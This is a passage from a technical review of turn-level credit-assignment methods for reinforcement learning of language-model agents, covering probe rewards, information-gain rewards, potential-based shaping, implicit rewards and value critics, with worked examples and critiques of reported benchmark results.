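| Weight of the penalty for drifting from the reference model (KL coefficient) | 0.01 |
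| Momentum scale | 5 |
| Probes | Fixed throughout |

The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, had to be very small. At higher rates, PAIR's rewards saturated within the first 100 updates, the advantages fell to nearly zero and task success dropped sharply. It is unclear where this begins, because Kim and colleagues report two different thresholds. In one appendix, rewards saturate at every higher rate they tried, starting from 10⁻⁶. In another, saturation starts at 5 × 10⁻⁶, while 10⁻⁶ only makes training more erratic and lowers the best success rate on GTA from 0.208 to 0.192.

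The fixed probes may help explain this sensitivity. Kim and colleagues fitted them to the original model's activations, but PAIR applies them to the activations of the model in training. Each update changes those activations, so they gradually become less like the ones the probes were fitted to. A small learning rate and a penalty for drifting both slow this change. Kim and colleagues found that refitting the second stage during training did not improve results on GTA.

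The drift penalty had a modest effect. With a coefficient of 0.01, the best success rate was 0.226, compared with 0.208 without the penalty. Several checkpoints (saved versions of the model) also did well, instead of just one. Coefficients of 0.1 or more visibly slowed learning.

Kim and colleagues tried momentum scales from 1 to 20 without the drift penalty. Success was 0.196 at 1, 0.186 at 2, 0.208 at 5 and 0.211 at 20. They conclude that only the order of magnitude matters, but all these differences amount to one or two GTA tasks, as do the differences for the drift penalty and the two lowest learning rates. The setting they adopted reached 0.226 in these tests and averaged 0.249 in the main experiment, a gap as large as most of the effects they were trying to measure.

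Performance also went up and down within each run. Kim and colleagues tested a checkpoint every 50 updates and kept the best. The best checkpoint came at update 50 in three of the nine runs and never at update 500. A developer using this reward would therefore need a reliable way to decide when to stop training.

### What each reward costs

PAIR's clearest advantage is its speed. Kim and colleagues estimate the time each type of reward takes per turn. With four attempts of up to ten turns, their training requires at most 40 rewards per update, or 20,000 over 500 updates:

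| Source of the reward | Time per turn | Time for 20,000 turns |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | about 0.2 ms | 4 seconds |
| Probability of the known correct answer | 30–50 ms | 10–17 minutes |
| Language model as judge | about 500 ms | 2.8 hours |
| Branching into new attempts | 5–25 s | 28–139 hours |

Unlike PAIR, the probability method has to run the model again with the correct answer in place. The judge is a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, which Kim and colleagues call over the internet. PAIR's figure doesn't include collecting attention weights or labelling turns.

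The totals also assume the rewards are computed one after another. A developer can send many requests to a judge at once, so the delay could be much shorter than 2.8 hours, although the fees would stay the same. Branching produces new attempts that the agent can also learn from, so only part of its total is for assigning credit.

Generating the attempts takes time whichever reward is used. If a full attempt takes 5 to 25 seconds, as Kim and colleagues estimate, 2,000 attempts run one at a time take about 3 to 14 hours. The probability method's 10 to 17 minutes would add only about 1–10% to that time. PAIR's speed is therefore a much bigger advantage over judges and branching than over other methods that use the agent's own predictions.

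## Credit from changes in the model's own predictions

PAIR scores a turn before the tool responds, so the score cannot reflect what the turn found. A second family of methods scores the turn after the response, by measuring how much the turn raised the probability that a language model gives to the correct answer. A search gets a lot of credit if it finds the decisive document and little or none if it finds nothing useful.

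### From probabilities to turn rewards

Let $b_k$ be the probability of the correct answer after turn $k$, and $b_0$ the probability before the first turn. To measure it, the training software appends the correct answer to the text so far and reads off the probability of each of its tokens. The agent never sees this answer. The reward for turn $k$ is the log-ratio

$$r_k = \log \frac{b_k}{b_{k-1}} = \log b_k - \log b_{k-1}$$

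Suppose an agent makes three searches, and the probability moves from 0.05 to 0.10, 0.08 and 0.40:

| Turn | Probability afterwards | Change | Log-ratio reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | +0.05 | +0.69 |
| 2 | 0.08 | −0.02 | −0.22 |
| 3 | 0.40 | +0.32 | +1.61 |
| Total | | +0.35 | +2.08 |

The total equals log(0.40/0.05), or log 8, because the intermediate terms cancel, or *telescope*. The agent cannot raise its total by adding useless turns, or by lowering the probability and raising it again. PAIR's rewards lack this protection if training sums them.

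The log-ratio measures relative change, so any doubling of the answer's probability earns 0.69. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.001 therefore earns 2.30, more than all three searches above, even though the answer is still very unlikely.

The probability $b_k$ also differs from the value $V$, which is the agent's chance of eventual success. An agent that has found the right web page but not yet opened it may have a high $V$ but a low $b_k$, because it could not answer correctly if it had to stop now.

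### Extra rewards that keep the best policy

Adding rewards to a task can change what the agent learns to do. A bonus for every search, for example, could teach it to keep searching. *Potential-based reward shaping*, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999, avoids this. The developer chooses a *potential* $\Phi$, a function that assigns a number to each state, and adds its change to the reward of each turn:

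$$F_k = \gamma\,\Phi(p_{k+1}) - \Phi(p_k)$$

As before, $p_k$ is the prefix of turn $k$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. $F_k$ is the log-ratio reward when $\gamma = 1$ and the potential is the logarithm of the answer's probability.

Under certain conditions, adding the extra rewards doesn't change which policies are best. For $\gamma = 1$, the extra rewards from turn $k$ onwards telescope to the final potential minus $\Phi(p_k)$. If the final potential is always zero, they total $-\Phi(p_k)$ whatever the agent does next. The value of every option at turn $k$ therefore shifts by the same amount, and the options keep the same order.

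This argument requires four things:

- The potential depends only on the state and stays fixed while the agent's options are compared.
- The discount factor in $F_k$ is the one used in training.
- Training counts all later rewards, and not only the turn's own.
- The potential at the end is the same for every attempt, usually zero.

To meet the last condition, the attempt in the example, which ends at a probability of 0.40, needs a closing reward of 0 − log 0.40, or +0.92, bringing its total to 3.00. An attempt that stays at 0.05 throughout gets a closing reward of 3.00, so its total is the same. Without closing rewards, the first attempt gets 2.08 more than the second. The guarantee doesn't cover this difference, though it may be a sensible bonus for finding evidence.

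In *TIPS*, Xie, Thomas and colleagues (2026) apply this theory to search agents. Their proof sets the final potential to zero, which they say is always possible by subtracting a constant. But subtracting a constant leaves every difference unchanged, and it cannot make different final probabilities all zero. A short program in their appendix computes plain differences, without a closing reward. If their training did the same, the guarantee does not strictly apply.

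The missing closing reward may even be why the method works. Xie and colleagues train with full, undiscounted sums of later rewards. With a closing reward, the sum for turn $k$ would be the outcome reward minus a number fixed before the turn began. It would contain no new information about the turn, so any benefit would have to come indirectly, through the critic.

### Adding up the changes

*Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) introduced IGPO, which takes its probabilities from the current policy. After each search, IGPO computes the average log-probability per token of the correct answer. The turn's reward is the change in this average since the previous turn. The final turn instead gets an outcome reward based on how many words the agent's answer shares with the correct one. IGPO standardises the two kinds of reward separately within a group of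 sixteen attempts. Each turn then receives the sum of its own standardised reward and all later ones.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions with Google searches, in at most ten turns. Its average score on seven benchmarks was 60.2, compared with 51.9 under GRPO. A 3-billion-parameter version scored 48.9, compared with 32.3 under GRPO. With the search rewards alone, the larger model scored 53.5 and the smaller one 34.6, only slightly above GRPO, so most of the gain required both kinds of reward.

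The search rewards let the agent learn from failed attempts. In one, the agent had to say which of two films had the younger director. It received a reward of +0.42 for looking up the directors' birth years, but then concluded that the man born earlier was younger and gave the wrong answer.

Wang, Dai and colleagues also tested whether agents trained with IGPO reach correct answers without good evidence. They took questions that both an IGPO-trained agent and a GRPO-trained agent had answered correctly, deleted the final answers from the records, and asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to infer them from the remaining text. For the 7B model, Gemini succeeded on 92.0% of the IGPO records and 89.0% of the GRPO records. The test covers only correct answers, but it suggests that the IGPO agent's searches supply the evidence for them.

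Summing the rewards can hide the credit for individual turns. In another example, the agent needs the birthday of a noblewoman's mother. The first search returns the noblewoman's own birth date and receives a reward of −0.39. The next two searches identify the mother and find her birthday, with rewards of +0.45 and +0.78. The first search also receives these later rewards, so its total is +0.84 before standardisation and without the outcome reward. The paper presents this as a case where IGPO penalises a bad search, but the penalty may well disappear.

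Standardising before summing also breaks telescoping. It subtracts the group's average change from every turn, so if the average is +0.3, five useless turns lower the total by 1.5 before division by the standard deviation. If the average is negative, useless turns receive positive credit instead. Cheng and colleagues found a related bias in mathematics.

*A²TGPO* changes both operations. It compares each turn's gain only with gains at the same turn number on the same question, and it rescales the sums so that early and late turns get updates of similar size. However, it has the error that Yao, Fu and colleagues found in comparisons by turn number.

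*IG-Search* (2026) also rewards searches for their information gain, but its improvement was smaller than IGPO's. With Qwen2.5-3B, it beat the best method that scores only whole attempts by an average of 1.6 points across seven benchmarks.

### Whose predictions to use

IGPO computes probabilities with the current policy, so its measure changes as the agent trains. TIPS uses a fixed copy of the policy and replaces it with a newer one every 200 updates. Its potential is the logarithm of the total probability of all accepted answers. Xie and colleagues scale the turn rewards to an average size of about 0.2, compared with 1 for a correct final answer, and train with PPO.

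TIPS raised the share of exactly correct answers from 37.3% under PPO to 41.7% with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 30.2% to 33.6% with the 3B version. The 7B model gained most on questions that require several documents. Its score rose from 34.5% to 43.0% on HotpotQA, a benchmark of such questions, but only from 42.0% to 43.4% on the simpler Natural Questions.

Xie and colleagues also tried taking the probabilities from other models. The 7B agent then scored 30.0% with a Qwen3-4B model that TIPS had already trained, and 29.0% with Llama 3.1-8B. Both results are far below plain PPO, although the Qwen3-4B model was a better search agent than the 7B model. One possible reason is that a document containing information the agent lacks may hardly change the probabilities of a model that already has that information. These results are good evidence that the agent's own predictions can be more useful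 than a stronger model's, although they come from only a few combinations of models.

*TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen copy of the starting model throughout training. TIPS did worse with a copy that was never refreshed than with one refreshed every 200 updates, but still did better than PPO. TRACE was less sensitive to the choice of copy. On one benchmark, it scored 36.1% with a copy from update 200 and 35.6% with the starting model. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the difference may be noise.

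TRACE also changes the formula. Let $\bar\ell_k$ be the average log-probability per token of the correct answer after turn $k$. The remaining gap is $d_k = 0.1 - \bar\ell_k$, and the turn's basic credit is

$$\delta_k = \log \frac{d_{k-1}}{d_k}$$

Halving the gap always gives a credit of 0.69. For a one-token answer with the probabilities in the earlier example, the credits are +0.25, −0.09 and +0.95, which still telescope to 1.11. Raising the probability from 0.0001 to 0.001 now gives only 0.28, because it closes a small part of a very large gap.

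The researchers trained the models on artificial questions that require several linked documents, with up to 60 tool calls per attempt. Averaged over four research benchmarks, Qwen3-4B scored 34.0 with TRACE and 29.5 with GRPO, while Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 38.1 with TRACE and 32.5 with GRPO. On BrowseComp-Plus, where agents search a fixed collection of documents, the 4B model scored 30.0 with GRPO, 32.4 with plain log-probability changes and 35.5 with the gap formula.

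### Evidence that pays off later

A search often returns only a list of links, and the probability rises when the agent opens the right one. A one-turn reward gives all the credit to opening the page, even though the search made that possible. IGPO's sums pass credit back over the whole attempt. TRACE passes it back over only three turns:

$$c_k = \frac{\delta_k + 0.8\,\delta_{k+1} + 0.64\,\delta_{k+2}}{2.44}$$

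If opening the page earns 0.95 and the turns around it earn nothing, this formula gives 0.39 to opening the page, 0.31 to the search before it and 0.25 to the turn before that. That earliest turn receives 0.25 whether or not it contributed anything. Turns near the end of an attempt also receive a discounted share of the outcome advantage. TRACE therefore no longer telescopes exactly, as Tao and colleagues acknowledge.

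Moderate look-ahead improved the 4B model's score on BrowseComp-Plus, but the longest look-ahead lowered it. The model scored 30.0 without any of these turn credits, 34.7 and 35.6 with moderate look-ahead, and 28.9 with the longest, which was below ordinary GRPO. Tao and colleagues suggest that distant turns are too loosely related to share credit.

### When the probability falls

The measured probability can fall even after a good turn. In one attempt that Xie and colleagues show, a search returned the correct answer, "Watchmen", but the probability fell slightly, so the search got a negative reward. They note that the drop may just be noise.

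Mistakes earlier in the attempt can cause larger errors in credit. Suppose Yusuf Rossi's agent has wrongly noted that the store has no thermostat that works with Google Home. When it later opens the product list, the model may still rely on the note, so the probability of the correct exchange barely rises and the useful lookup gets little credit. A repair turn that overcomes the mistake gets positive credit. Because the method measures progress towards the correct answer, it does not directly reward a turn for fitting a mistaken prefix, unlike a probe that tracks belief-consistency.

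Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, ignore falls altogether. Their method, Delta-Belief RL, trains an agent to play 20 Questions, in which it must identify a secret word by asking yes/no questions. After each reply, the software measures the probability that the current policy gives to the secret word. The turn's reward is

$$r_k = R + 0.1\,\max\!\Big(\log\frac{b_k}{b_{k-1}},\,0\Big) + \text{penalties}$$

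where $R$ is the outcome reward, which every turn receives, and the penalties discourage repeated questions, long games and badly formatted output. The method then standardises these rewards across attempts at each turn number.

Before training, the researchers tested whether the signal was useful by sampling eight questions at each turn, simulating the replies and keeping the question that most raised the secret word's probability. This clearly improved the success rate. A deployed agent cannot use this method because it requires knowing the secret word, but the result supports using the signal as a reward.

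A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with Delta-Belief RL reached a success rate of 24.8%, compared with 16.5% under GRPO. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the rates were 33.7% and 24.4%. The agents trained with Delta-Belief RL also learned to ask fewer and less repetitive questions. Both methods penalised long games, so the penalty alone does not explain the difference.

The drawback of ignoring falls is that the rewards no longer telescope. In the example with three searches, they add up to 2.30 instead of 2.08 (before the factor of 0.1). An agent whose probability kept moving between 0.08 and 0.10 would receive 0.22 for every rise and lose nothing for the falls. The penalties for long and repetitive games limit the incentive to do this. Turns where the probability falls can still get negative credit, since a reward of zero may be below the group's average.

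The evidence on ignoring falls in probability is mixed. Auzina and colleagues found that training was less stable when they kept the negative changes. Xie and colleagues tried a stricter rule that rewarded a turn only if it raised the probability to a new high. The 7B model scored 35.2% with this rule, 40.9% with ordinary changes, and 37.3% with PPO without turn rewards. The two studies used different rules and tasks, so neither result settles whether falls should be ignored.

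In all three projects, the turn rewards had to stay small relative to the outcome reward. Training collapsed in 20 Questions when Auzina and colleagues raised the turn-reward factor from 0.1 to 0.5 or more. TRACE's score fell from 35.6 to 31.1 at the highest weight tested, and a Qwen3-4B agent trained with TIPS scored 3.4% below PPO when the turn rewards were large.

### Hints in place of answers

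Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentOPSD*, measure the probability of the agent's own output instead of the correct answer. They compute it twice with the current policy, once from the ordinary prefix and once with a written hint added. The hint describes useful steps for that kind of task. If $c^+$ is the hint, the evidence for turn $k$ is

$$e_k = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_k \mid p_k, c^+)}{\pi_\theta(y_k \mid p_k)}$$

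A positive value means the hint makes the agent's output more likely. The hint stands in for knowledge of how successful attempts proceed, so the evidence is less reliable when the hint is poor.

The method turns this evidence into a running estimate of success. It converts the group's success rate to a logit, adds each turn's evidence and converts the result back to a probability. A setting can reduce the weight of older evidence. A turn's importance is the change it makes to the estimate, so the same evidence counts for less when the estimate is already close to 0 or 1.

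Suppose the hint for Rossi's task is to collect all the items before submitting an exchange, and the group's success rate is 25%. The effects of the hint below are invented, and older evidence does not fade:

| Turn in the failed attempt | Effect of the hint on its probability | Evidence | Estimate afterwards | Change | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User lookup | 3 times as likely | +1.10 | 0.50 | +0.25 | −0.37 |
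| Order lookup | 3 times as likely | +1.10 | 0.75 | +0.25 | −0.37 |
| Keyboard exchange alone | 9 times less likely | −2.20 | 0.25 | −0.50 | −0.87 |

GRPO would give all three turns −0.58. AgentOPSD multiplies that advantage by a weight that depends on how the turn's change in the estimate compares with the changes at other turns in the attempt. The larger weights go to turns that lowered the estimate in a failed attempt or raised it in a successful one. The table uses an assumed weight range of 0.5 to 1.5. Because AgentOPSD only multiplies the advantage by a positive weight, it cannot reverse the sign of a turn's credit or learn from tied groups. The earlier method that divides up the outcome advantage has the same limits.

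On ALFWorld, a simulated housework benchmark, AgentOPSD raised success from 81.2% under GRPO to 89.1% with Qwen2.5-7B, and from 75.0% to 84.4% with the 3B version. Other methods that used the same hints did almost as well, with one reaching 88.4% on the 7B model and another matching the 84.4% on the 3B model. On WebShop's 128 test tasks, AgentOPSD solved 79.7% with the 7B model, compared with 72.6% for GRPO and 82.8% for a competing method that used hints. Much of AgentOPSD's advantage over GRPO may therefore come from the hints.

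The 7B model's average score across seven search benchmarks also rose from 42.0 to 49.2, but about two-thirds of that gain comes from Bamboogle, where GRPO scored 37.6, well below the untrained model's 63.7. The gain may therefore reflect a failed GRPO run more than better credit assignment.

### Tasks without one short answer

All five methods need an outcome reward and some further information for each training task:

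| Method | Text whose probability it measures | Model that supplies the probability | Information needed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGPO | Correct answer | Current policy | A correct answer |
| TIPS | Any accepted answer | Recent copy of the policy | All accepted answers |
| Delta-Belief RL | Secret word | Current policy | The secret word |
| TRACE | Correct answer | Frozen starting model | A correct answer |
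| AgentOPSD | Agent's own output | Current policy, with and without a hint | A relevant hint |

IGPO can penalise a search that finds a valid answer if training accepts only a different one. One training question was "Who is the author of Childhood?", with Leo Tolstoy as the expected answer. The agent found a book of that name by Nathalie Sarraute, and its search earned a reward of −0.81. GRPO would also mark the final answer wrong, but IGPO adds a separate penalty for the search. IGPO did worse than GRPO on 3.6% of test questions, and Wang, Dai and colleagues identify questions with several valid answers as the main reason.

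In Rossi's task, the correct result is a single exchange call, short enough to score. But the call could list either the keyboard or the thermostat first, and a method that scores only one order would undervalue progress towards the other. TIPS can add the probabilities of both versions. Adding every version soon becomes impractical, since five items have 120 possible orders and a software repair can have too many correct versions to list.

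*Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* groups the model's possible outputs by meaning before measuring information gain, so different wordings of the same answer count together. It reports improvements on question answering and mathematics. This grouping helps less when correct results differ in substance, as two repairs of the same program can.

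*InfoPO* avoids the problem by rewarding turns whose responses change the agent's next action. It gives these rewards more weight when the outcomes in a group hardly differ. But a response can make the next action worse, so the outcome reward is still needed to direct the agent toward completing the task.

Another option is to train on tasks with known answers and hope that the skill transfers. Auzina and colleagues tested their 20 Questions agents, without further training, on simulated customer service, where the agent has to find out what is wrong with a product and suggest a fix. Their agents succeeded more often than agents trained on 20 Questions with GRPO, by 5.1 percentage points for the smaller model and 11.1 for the larger one.

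## Value estimates and implicit rewards learned together with the agent

Methods that use implicit rewards or value estimates learn to score turns from outcome rewards alone. Their scores are unreliable at first and improve as the agent finishes more attempts.

### How a ratio of probabilities becomes a reward

Suppose training rewards the agent for good results but penalises it for moving away from a fixed reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. At a given prefix $p$, the best policy maximises

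$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid p)\Big[Q(p,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid p)}\Big]$$

where $Q(p,y)$ is the expected final reward after output $y$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is

$$\pi^*(y \mid p) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid p)\, e^{Q(p,y)/\beta}}{Z(p)}$$

where $Z(p)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

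$$\beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid p)} = Q(p,y) - V(p), \qquad V(p) = \beta \log Z(p)$$

The right-hand side is the turn's advantage, except that $Q$ and $V$ also include the penalty. Anyone with both models can therefore compute this advantage from two probabilities.

Suppose Yusuf Rossi's agent can either ask about the second item, which leads to success ($Q = 1$), or submit the exchange for the keyboard alone, which leads to failure ($Q = 0$). The reference model gives each option a probability of 0.5, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The best policy then gives the question a probability of 0.881 and the exchange 0.119. The credits are 0.5 × log(0.881/0.5) = +0.28 and 0.5 × log(0.119/0.5) = −0.72, which differ by exactly 1, as the rewards do.

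Earlier work used this ratio as a reward for single answers, where each token fully determines the next prefix. In that setting, the ratios add up to the final reward minus a starting value that is the same for every attempt at the task. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that this equality doesn't hold for agents, because tools and users respond unpredictably. A lucky response from a tool or user can raise the final reward without changing any ratio. The paper proves that the ratio still equals the advantage, which is arguably better for assigning credit because it leaves out this luck.

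Oh and colleagues used the ratio to score finished attempts, not to train agents. They compared publicly released models with their base versions, such as Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-9B-Base. Without any training on the tasks, the ratio predicted success better than several existing reward models. But for each task they chose whichever way of combining token scores worked best, so the results look somewhat better than a developer could expect on a new task.

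The proof also assumes a fully trained policy, which doesn't exist during training. Methods that use implicit rewards during training therefore first define a turn's score as the log-ratio between a scorer and a reference model, then train the scorer until each attempt's total score agrees with its outcome.

### Ranking whole attempts to score single turns

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* introduces iStar, in which the scorer $\pi_\phi$ is a second language model that usually starts as a copy of the agent's base model. The reference is the most recent earlier version of the policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. A turn's score is

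$$r_k = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_k \mid p_k)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_k \mid p_k)}$$

In each round, the agent makes eight attempts at a task. The software pairs better attempts ($\tau^+$) with worse ones ($\tau^-$) and updates the scorer to reduce

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\sum_{k \in \tau^+} r_k - \sum_{k \in \tau^-} r_k\Big)$$

This loss contains only totals, so no single pair shows which turn made the difference. The scorer has to learn that from many pairs. If agents often submit one item too early in failed attempts and rarely in successful ones, lowering the score of that action improves the fit to many pairs.

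iStar then standardises the turn scores across all turns in the group and adds them to the usual advantage for the whole attempt. If Rossi's failed attempt has an advantage of −0.58, and the standardised scores are +0.9 for the order lookup and −1.6 for the premature exchange, the two turns get +0.32 and −2.18. The lookup therefore gets positive credit even though the attempt failed.

Most tests of iStar used RLOO, a method similar to GRPO that compares each attempt with the average of the others. Averaged over three runs, adding iStar raised the success rate on WebShop from 77.4% to 86.5% with a 7-billion-parameter model, and on VisualSokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, from 86.3% to 91.7%. On WebShop, RLOO with iStar matched the best score of RLOO alone in about half as many updates.

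iStar worked better when it kept the turn scores separate from the outcome reward. In single runs on WebShop, success was 76.6% with outcomes alone and 89.1% with iStar. Adding the turn scores to the outcome reward before computing advantages gave 81.3%, and scoring each token instead of each turn gave 82.0%.

iStar also works when software cannot check the result, as long as something can rank the attempts. In SOTOPIA, two language models act out a social situation with private goals, and GPT-4o grades how well the agent achieved its goal on a scale from 0 to 10. On the hard scenarios, iStar raised the score of a Llama model from 7.92 under GRPO to 8.06 when it talked to itself, and from 6.68 to 7.16 when it talked to GPT-4o. The paper calls these gains 14% and 48%, but they are 0.14 and 0.48 points, or about 2% and 7%.

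### Tutoring, writing and medical advice

Wang, Chen and colleagues developed ITPO for conversations in which the user reveals information gradually. For example, a student may state only part of a mathematics problem, so the tutor has to ask for the rest. ITPO trains its scorer on each attempt's outcome instead of ranking pairs. It passes the attempt's total score through $\sigma$ and trains the scorer so that the result matches the outcome reward, which lies between 0 and 1.

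They found that the scale of these scores kept drifting during training, even on a fixed set of conversations. Their normalised version, Norm-ITPO, therefore uses the scores only to divide up the outcome reward $R$:

$$\tilde r_k = R \cdot \frac{e^{r_k/\eta}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\eta}}$$

The temperature $\eta$ controls how evenly the outcome is divided among the turns. With $\eta = 1$, turn scores of 1.2, 0.2 and −0.4 give shares of 64%, 23% and 13%. If the outcome is 0.8, the turns receive 0.51, 0.19 and 0.10. The agent can't gain by adding turns, because the rewards always add up to the outcome. But an outcome of 0 gives every turn a reward of 0, so the rewards for a failed attempt don't show which of its turns were good.

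The table gives results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct trained with GRPO. A larger Qwen model simulated the user. The random-split control divides the outcome reward randomly among the turns.

| Task | Measure | Same reward for all turns | Random split | ITPO | Norm-ITPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics tutoring | Correct answers (%) | 26.4 | 26.6 | 26.4 | 31.1 |
| Document writing | Overlap with the target text (BLEU) | 39.3 | 38.5 | 44.6 | 42.8 |
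| Medical advice | Diagnosis score | 66.4 | 62.0 | 67.6 | 71.7 |

The random split did no better than a shared reward, so the gains come from how the scorer divides credit. In tutoring, Wang and colleagues report a 34.4% improvement with RLOO, but their score also subtracts about five points per thousand tokens. Correct answers rose only from 29.1% to 32.5%, and much of the remaining improvement came from shorter replies.

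They also compared the scores with the judgement of three experts, who picked the best and worst turns in 32 tutoring, writing or medical conversations, making 64 choices. Norm-ITPO's scorer agreed with 48 of these choices, ITPO's with 47 and Gemini 3.0 Pro with 58, where 16 would be expected by chance. This is good evidence that a scorer can learn from outcomes alone which turns people consider important. However, the sample is small, and a turn that looks good to an expert may not be the one that caused the result.

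### How a late success reaches an earlier turn

Temporal-difference learning, the method behind AgentPRM, adjusts each value estimate by a fraction of its *temporal-difference error*:

$$\delta_k = R_k + \gamma V(p_{k+1}) - V(p_k)$$

After the last turn, $V(p_{k+1})$ is zero. If the estimates are accurate, the error equals the turn's advantage on average.

Suppose a task takes three turns, the only reward is 1 for success at the end, and $\gamma$ is 1. The scorer starts with a value of 0.20 everywhere. After each attempt, it moves every value half of the way towards its new target, so it adds half of $\delta_k$. The agent then succeeds three times by the same route:

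| | Value before turn 1 | Value before turn 2 | Value before turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| After one success | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| After two successes | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| After three successes | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

The first success changes only the last value, because 1 − 0.20 is the only nonzero error. In the second attempt, turn 2 leads to a prefix now worth 0.60, so the value before turn 2 rises. After the third attempt, the value before turn 1 rises too. A real agent rarely sees the same prefix twice, so a neural network has to apply what it learned from one prefix to similar ones.

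*Generalized advantage estimation* (GAE) speeds this up by also giving each turn a share of later errors:

$$A_k = \delta_k + \gamma\lambda A_{k+1}$$

The setting $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the first success already gives the three turns advantages of +0.72, +0.76 and +0.80.

But a high $\lambda$ also penalizes earlier turns for later mistakes. Suppose the values have reached the last row of the table and the agent makes a fatal mistake at turn 3. The errors are +0.30, +0.30 and −0.90. With $\lambda = 0$, the first two turns keep their positive credit. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the advantages are −0.23, −0.56 and −0.90, so the good turns are again penalized for the mistake at turn 3. A high $\lambda$ is therefore most useful early in training, when the values are still unreliable.

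Values can also change from one token to the next, but most of the change happens between turns. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined a critic's values in 2,048 attempts by a search agent and found that differences between turns accounted for 89.5% of the variance in the median attempt. The small differences within turns were still useful. A 4-billion-parameter agent scored 39.3% on BrowseComp-Plus when trained with GRPO, 41.8% with turn-level credit alone, and 48.1% when credit for individual tokens was added. Each figure comes from one training run, and the critic is a separate network.

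### Reading values from the policy's own output

PPO's separate critic is often as large as the agent, which makes training expensive. Liang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *SAPO*, make the policy estimate values itself. Before choosing each token, a language model computes a raw score for every entry in its vocabulary. SAPO reserves two entries that the agent can never write and uses the difference between their raw scores as the value:

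$$V(p_k) = R_{\max}\,\frac{z_+(p_k) - z_-(p_k)}{\tau_v}$$

Here $z_+$ and $z_-$ are the two raw scores, $R_{\max}$ is the reward for success and $\tau_v$ is a scaling constant. If $z_+ = 3.1$, $z_- = 2.6$, $R_{\max} = 10$ and $\tau_v = 1$, the estimated value is 5.

SAPO reads this value at the end of each prefix, before the agent starts its next output, and uses it to compute turn-level advantages with GAE. It also reads a $Q$ estimate at the end of the output. The $Q$ estimate isn't used in the advantages, but training it improves the shared network's value estimates. Without the $Q$ estimate, success on ALFWorld fell from 96.1% to 91.2% with the 7-billion-parameter model.

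Because the value estimate serves as the baseline, the agent needs only one attempt at each task instead of a group. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three runs:

| Benchmark | Model size | GRPO | PPO with a separate critic | SAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 1.5B | 72.8 | 93.0 | 94.6 |
| ALFWorld | 7B | 77.6 | 95.8 | 96.1 |
| ALFWorld | 14B | 83.8 | 97.9 | 98.7 |
| WebShop | 1.5B | 56.8 | 65.6 | 66.0 |
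| WebShop | 7B | 66.1 | 82.3 | 83.6 |
| WebShop | 14B | 77.2 | 84.8 | 84.4 |

SAPO and PPO perform about equally well, so the improvement over GRPO seems to come from using turn-level values, regardless of which model computes them. Computing them with the policy itself mainly saves memory and time. Compared with PPO, it cut peak memory by 15–36% and time per update by about 23%.

The GRPO results for the two smaller models match those in the earlier GiGPO paper exactly, including the error margins, so Liang and colleagues probably copied them. The 14B results are the safer comparison, and in them SAPO beats GRPO by 14.9 points on ALFWorld and 7.2 on WebShop.

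Learning values in the same network as the agent can disturb the agent's language. SAPO limits this by dividing the values it trains on by $R_{\max}$, which keeps the raw scores small. When Liang and colleagues removed this scaling, success on ALFWorld fell to 85.7% with the 7B model and to 80.5% with the 1.5B model.

### A small critic cut from the starting model

*VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds a critic from only the first two layers of the agent's starting model, which has 28 layers in the text experiments. It adds two linear outputs, one to estimate a value before each turn and one to estimate a value before each token.

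VETTA is a borderline case of an internal reward model. Its critic shares its origin with the agent, but it has its own weights, processes the text separately and does not receive the agent's current activations. The critic is closer to a version of PPO's critic that takes less compute than to a probe.

The two outputs produce separate advantages, which VETTA combines as follows:

$$A_{k,j} = A_k^{\text{turn}} + \alpha\big(A_{k,j}^{\text{tok}} - \bar A_k^{\text{tok}}\big)$$

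Here $j$ indexes the tokens in turn $k$, $\bar A_k^{\text{tok}}$ is their average advantage and $\alpha$ is a weight. Suppose the turn's advantage is −0.5, the advantages of its three tokens are 0.1, −0.2 and −0.5, and $\alpha$ is 1. The tokens then receive −0.2, −0.5 and −0.8, which still average −0.5. Subtracting the average raised success on WebShop with a 1.5B model from 55.0% to 72.8%.

With a 7B model, VETTA reached 95.5% on ALFWorld and 76.0% on WebShop. The GRPO figures that Chen and colleagues give for comparison, 77.6% and 66.1%, come from the GiGPO paper. They ran GRPO themselves on Sokoban, with a 3B model, and on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, with a 7B model:

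| Benchmark | GRPO | PPO with turn-level values | VETTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, reward mainly at the end | 28.7 | 78.1 | 84.9 |
| Sokoban, rewards along the way | 60.9 | 78.7 | 80.7 |
| ScienceWorld | 38.1 | 50.7 | 52.2 |

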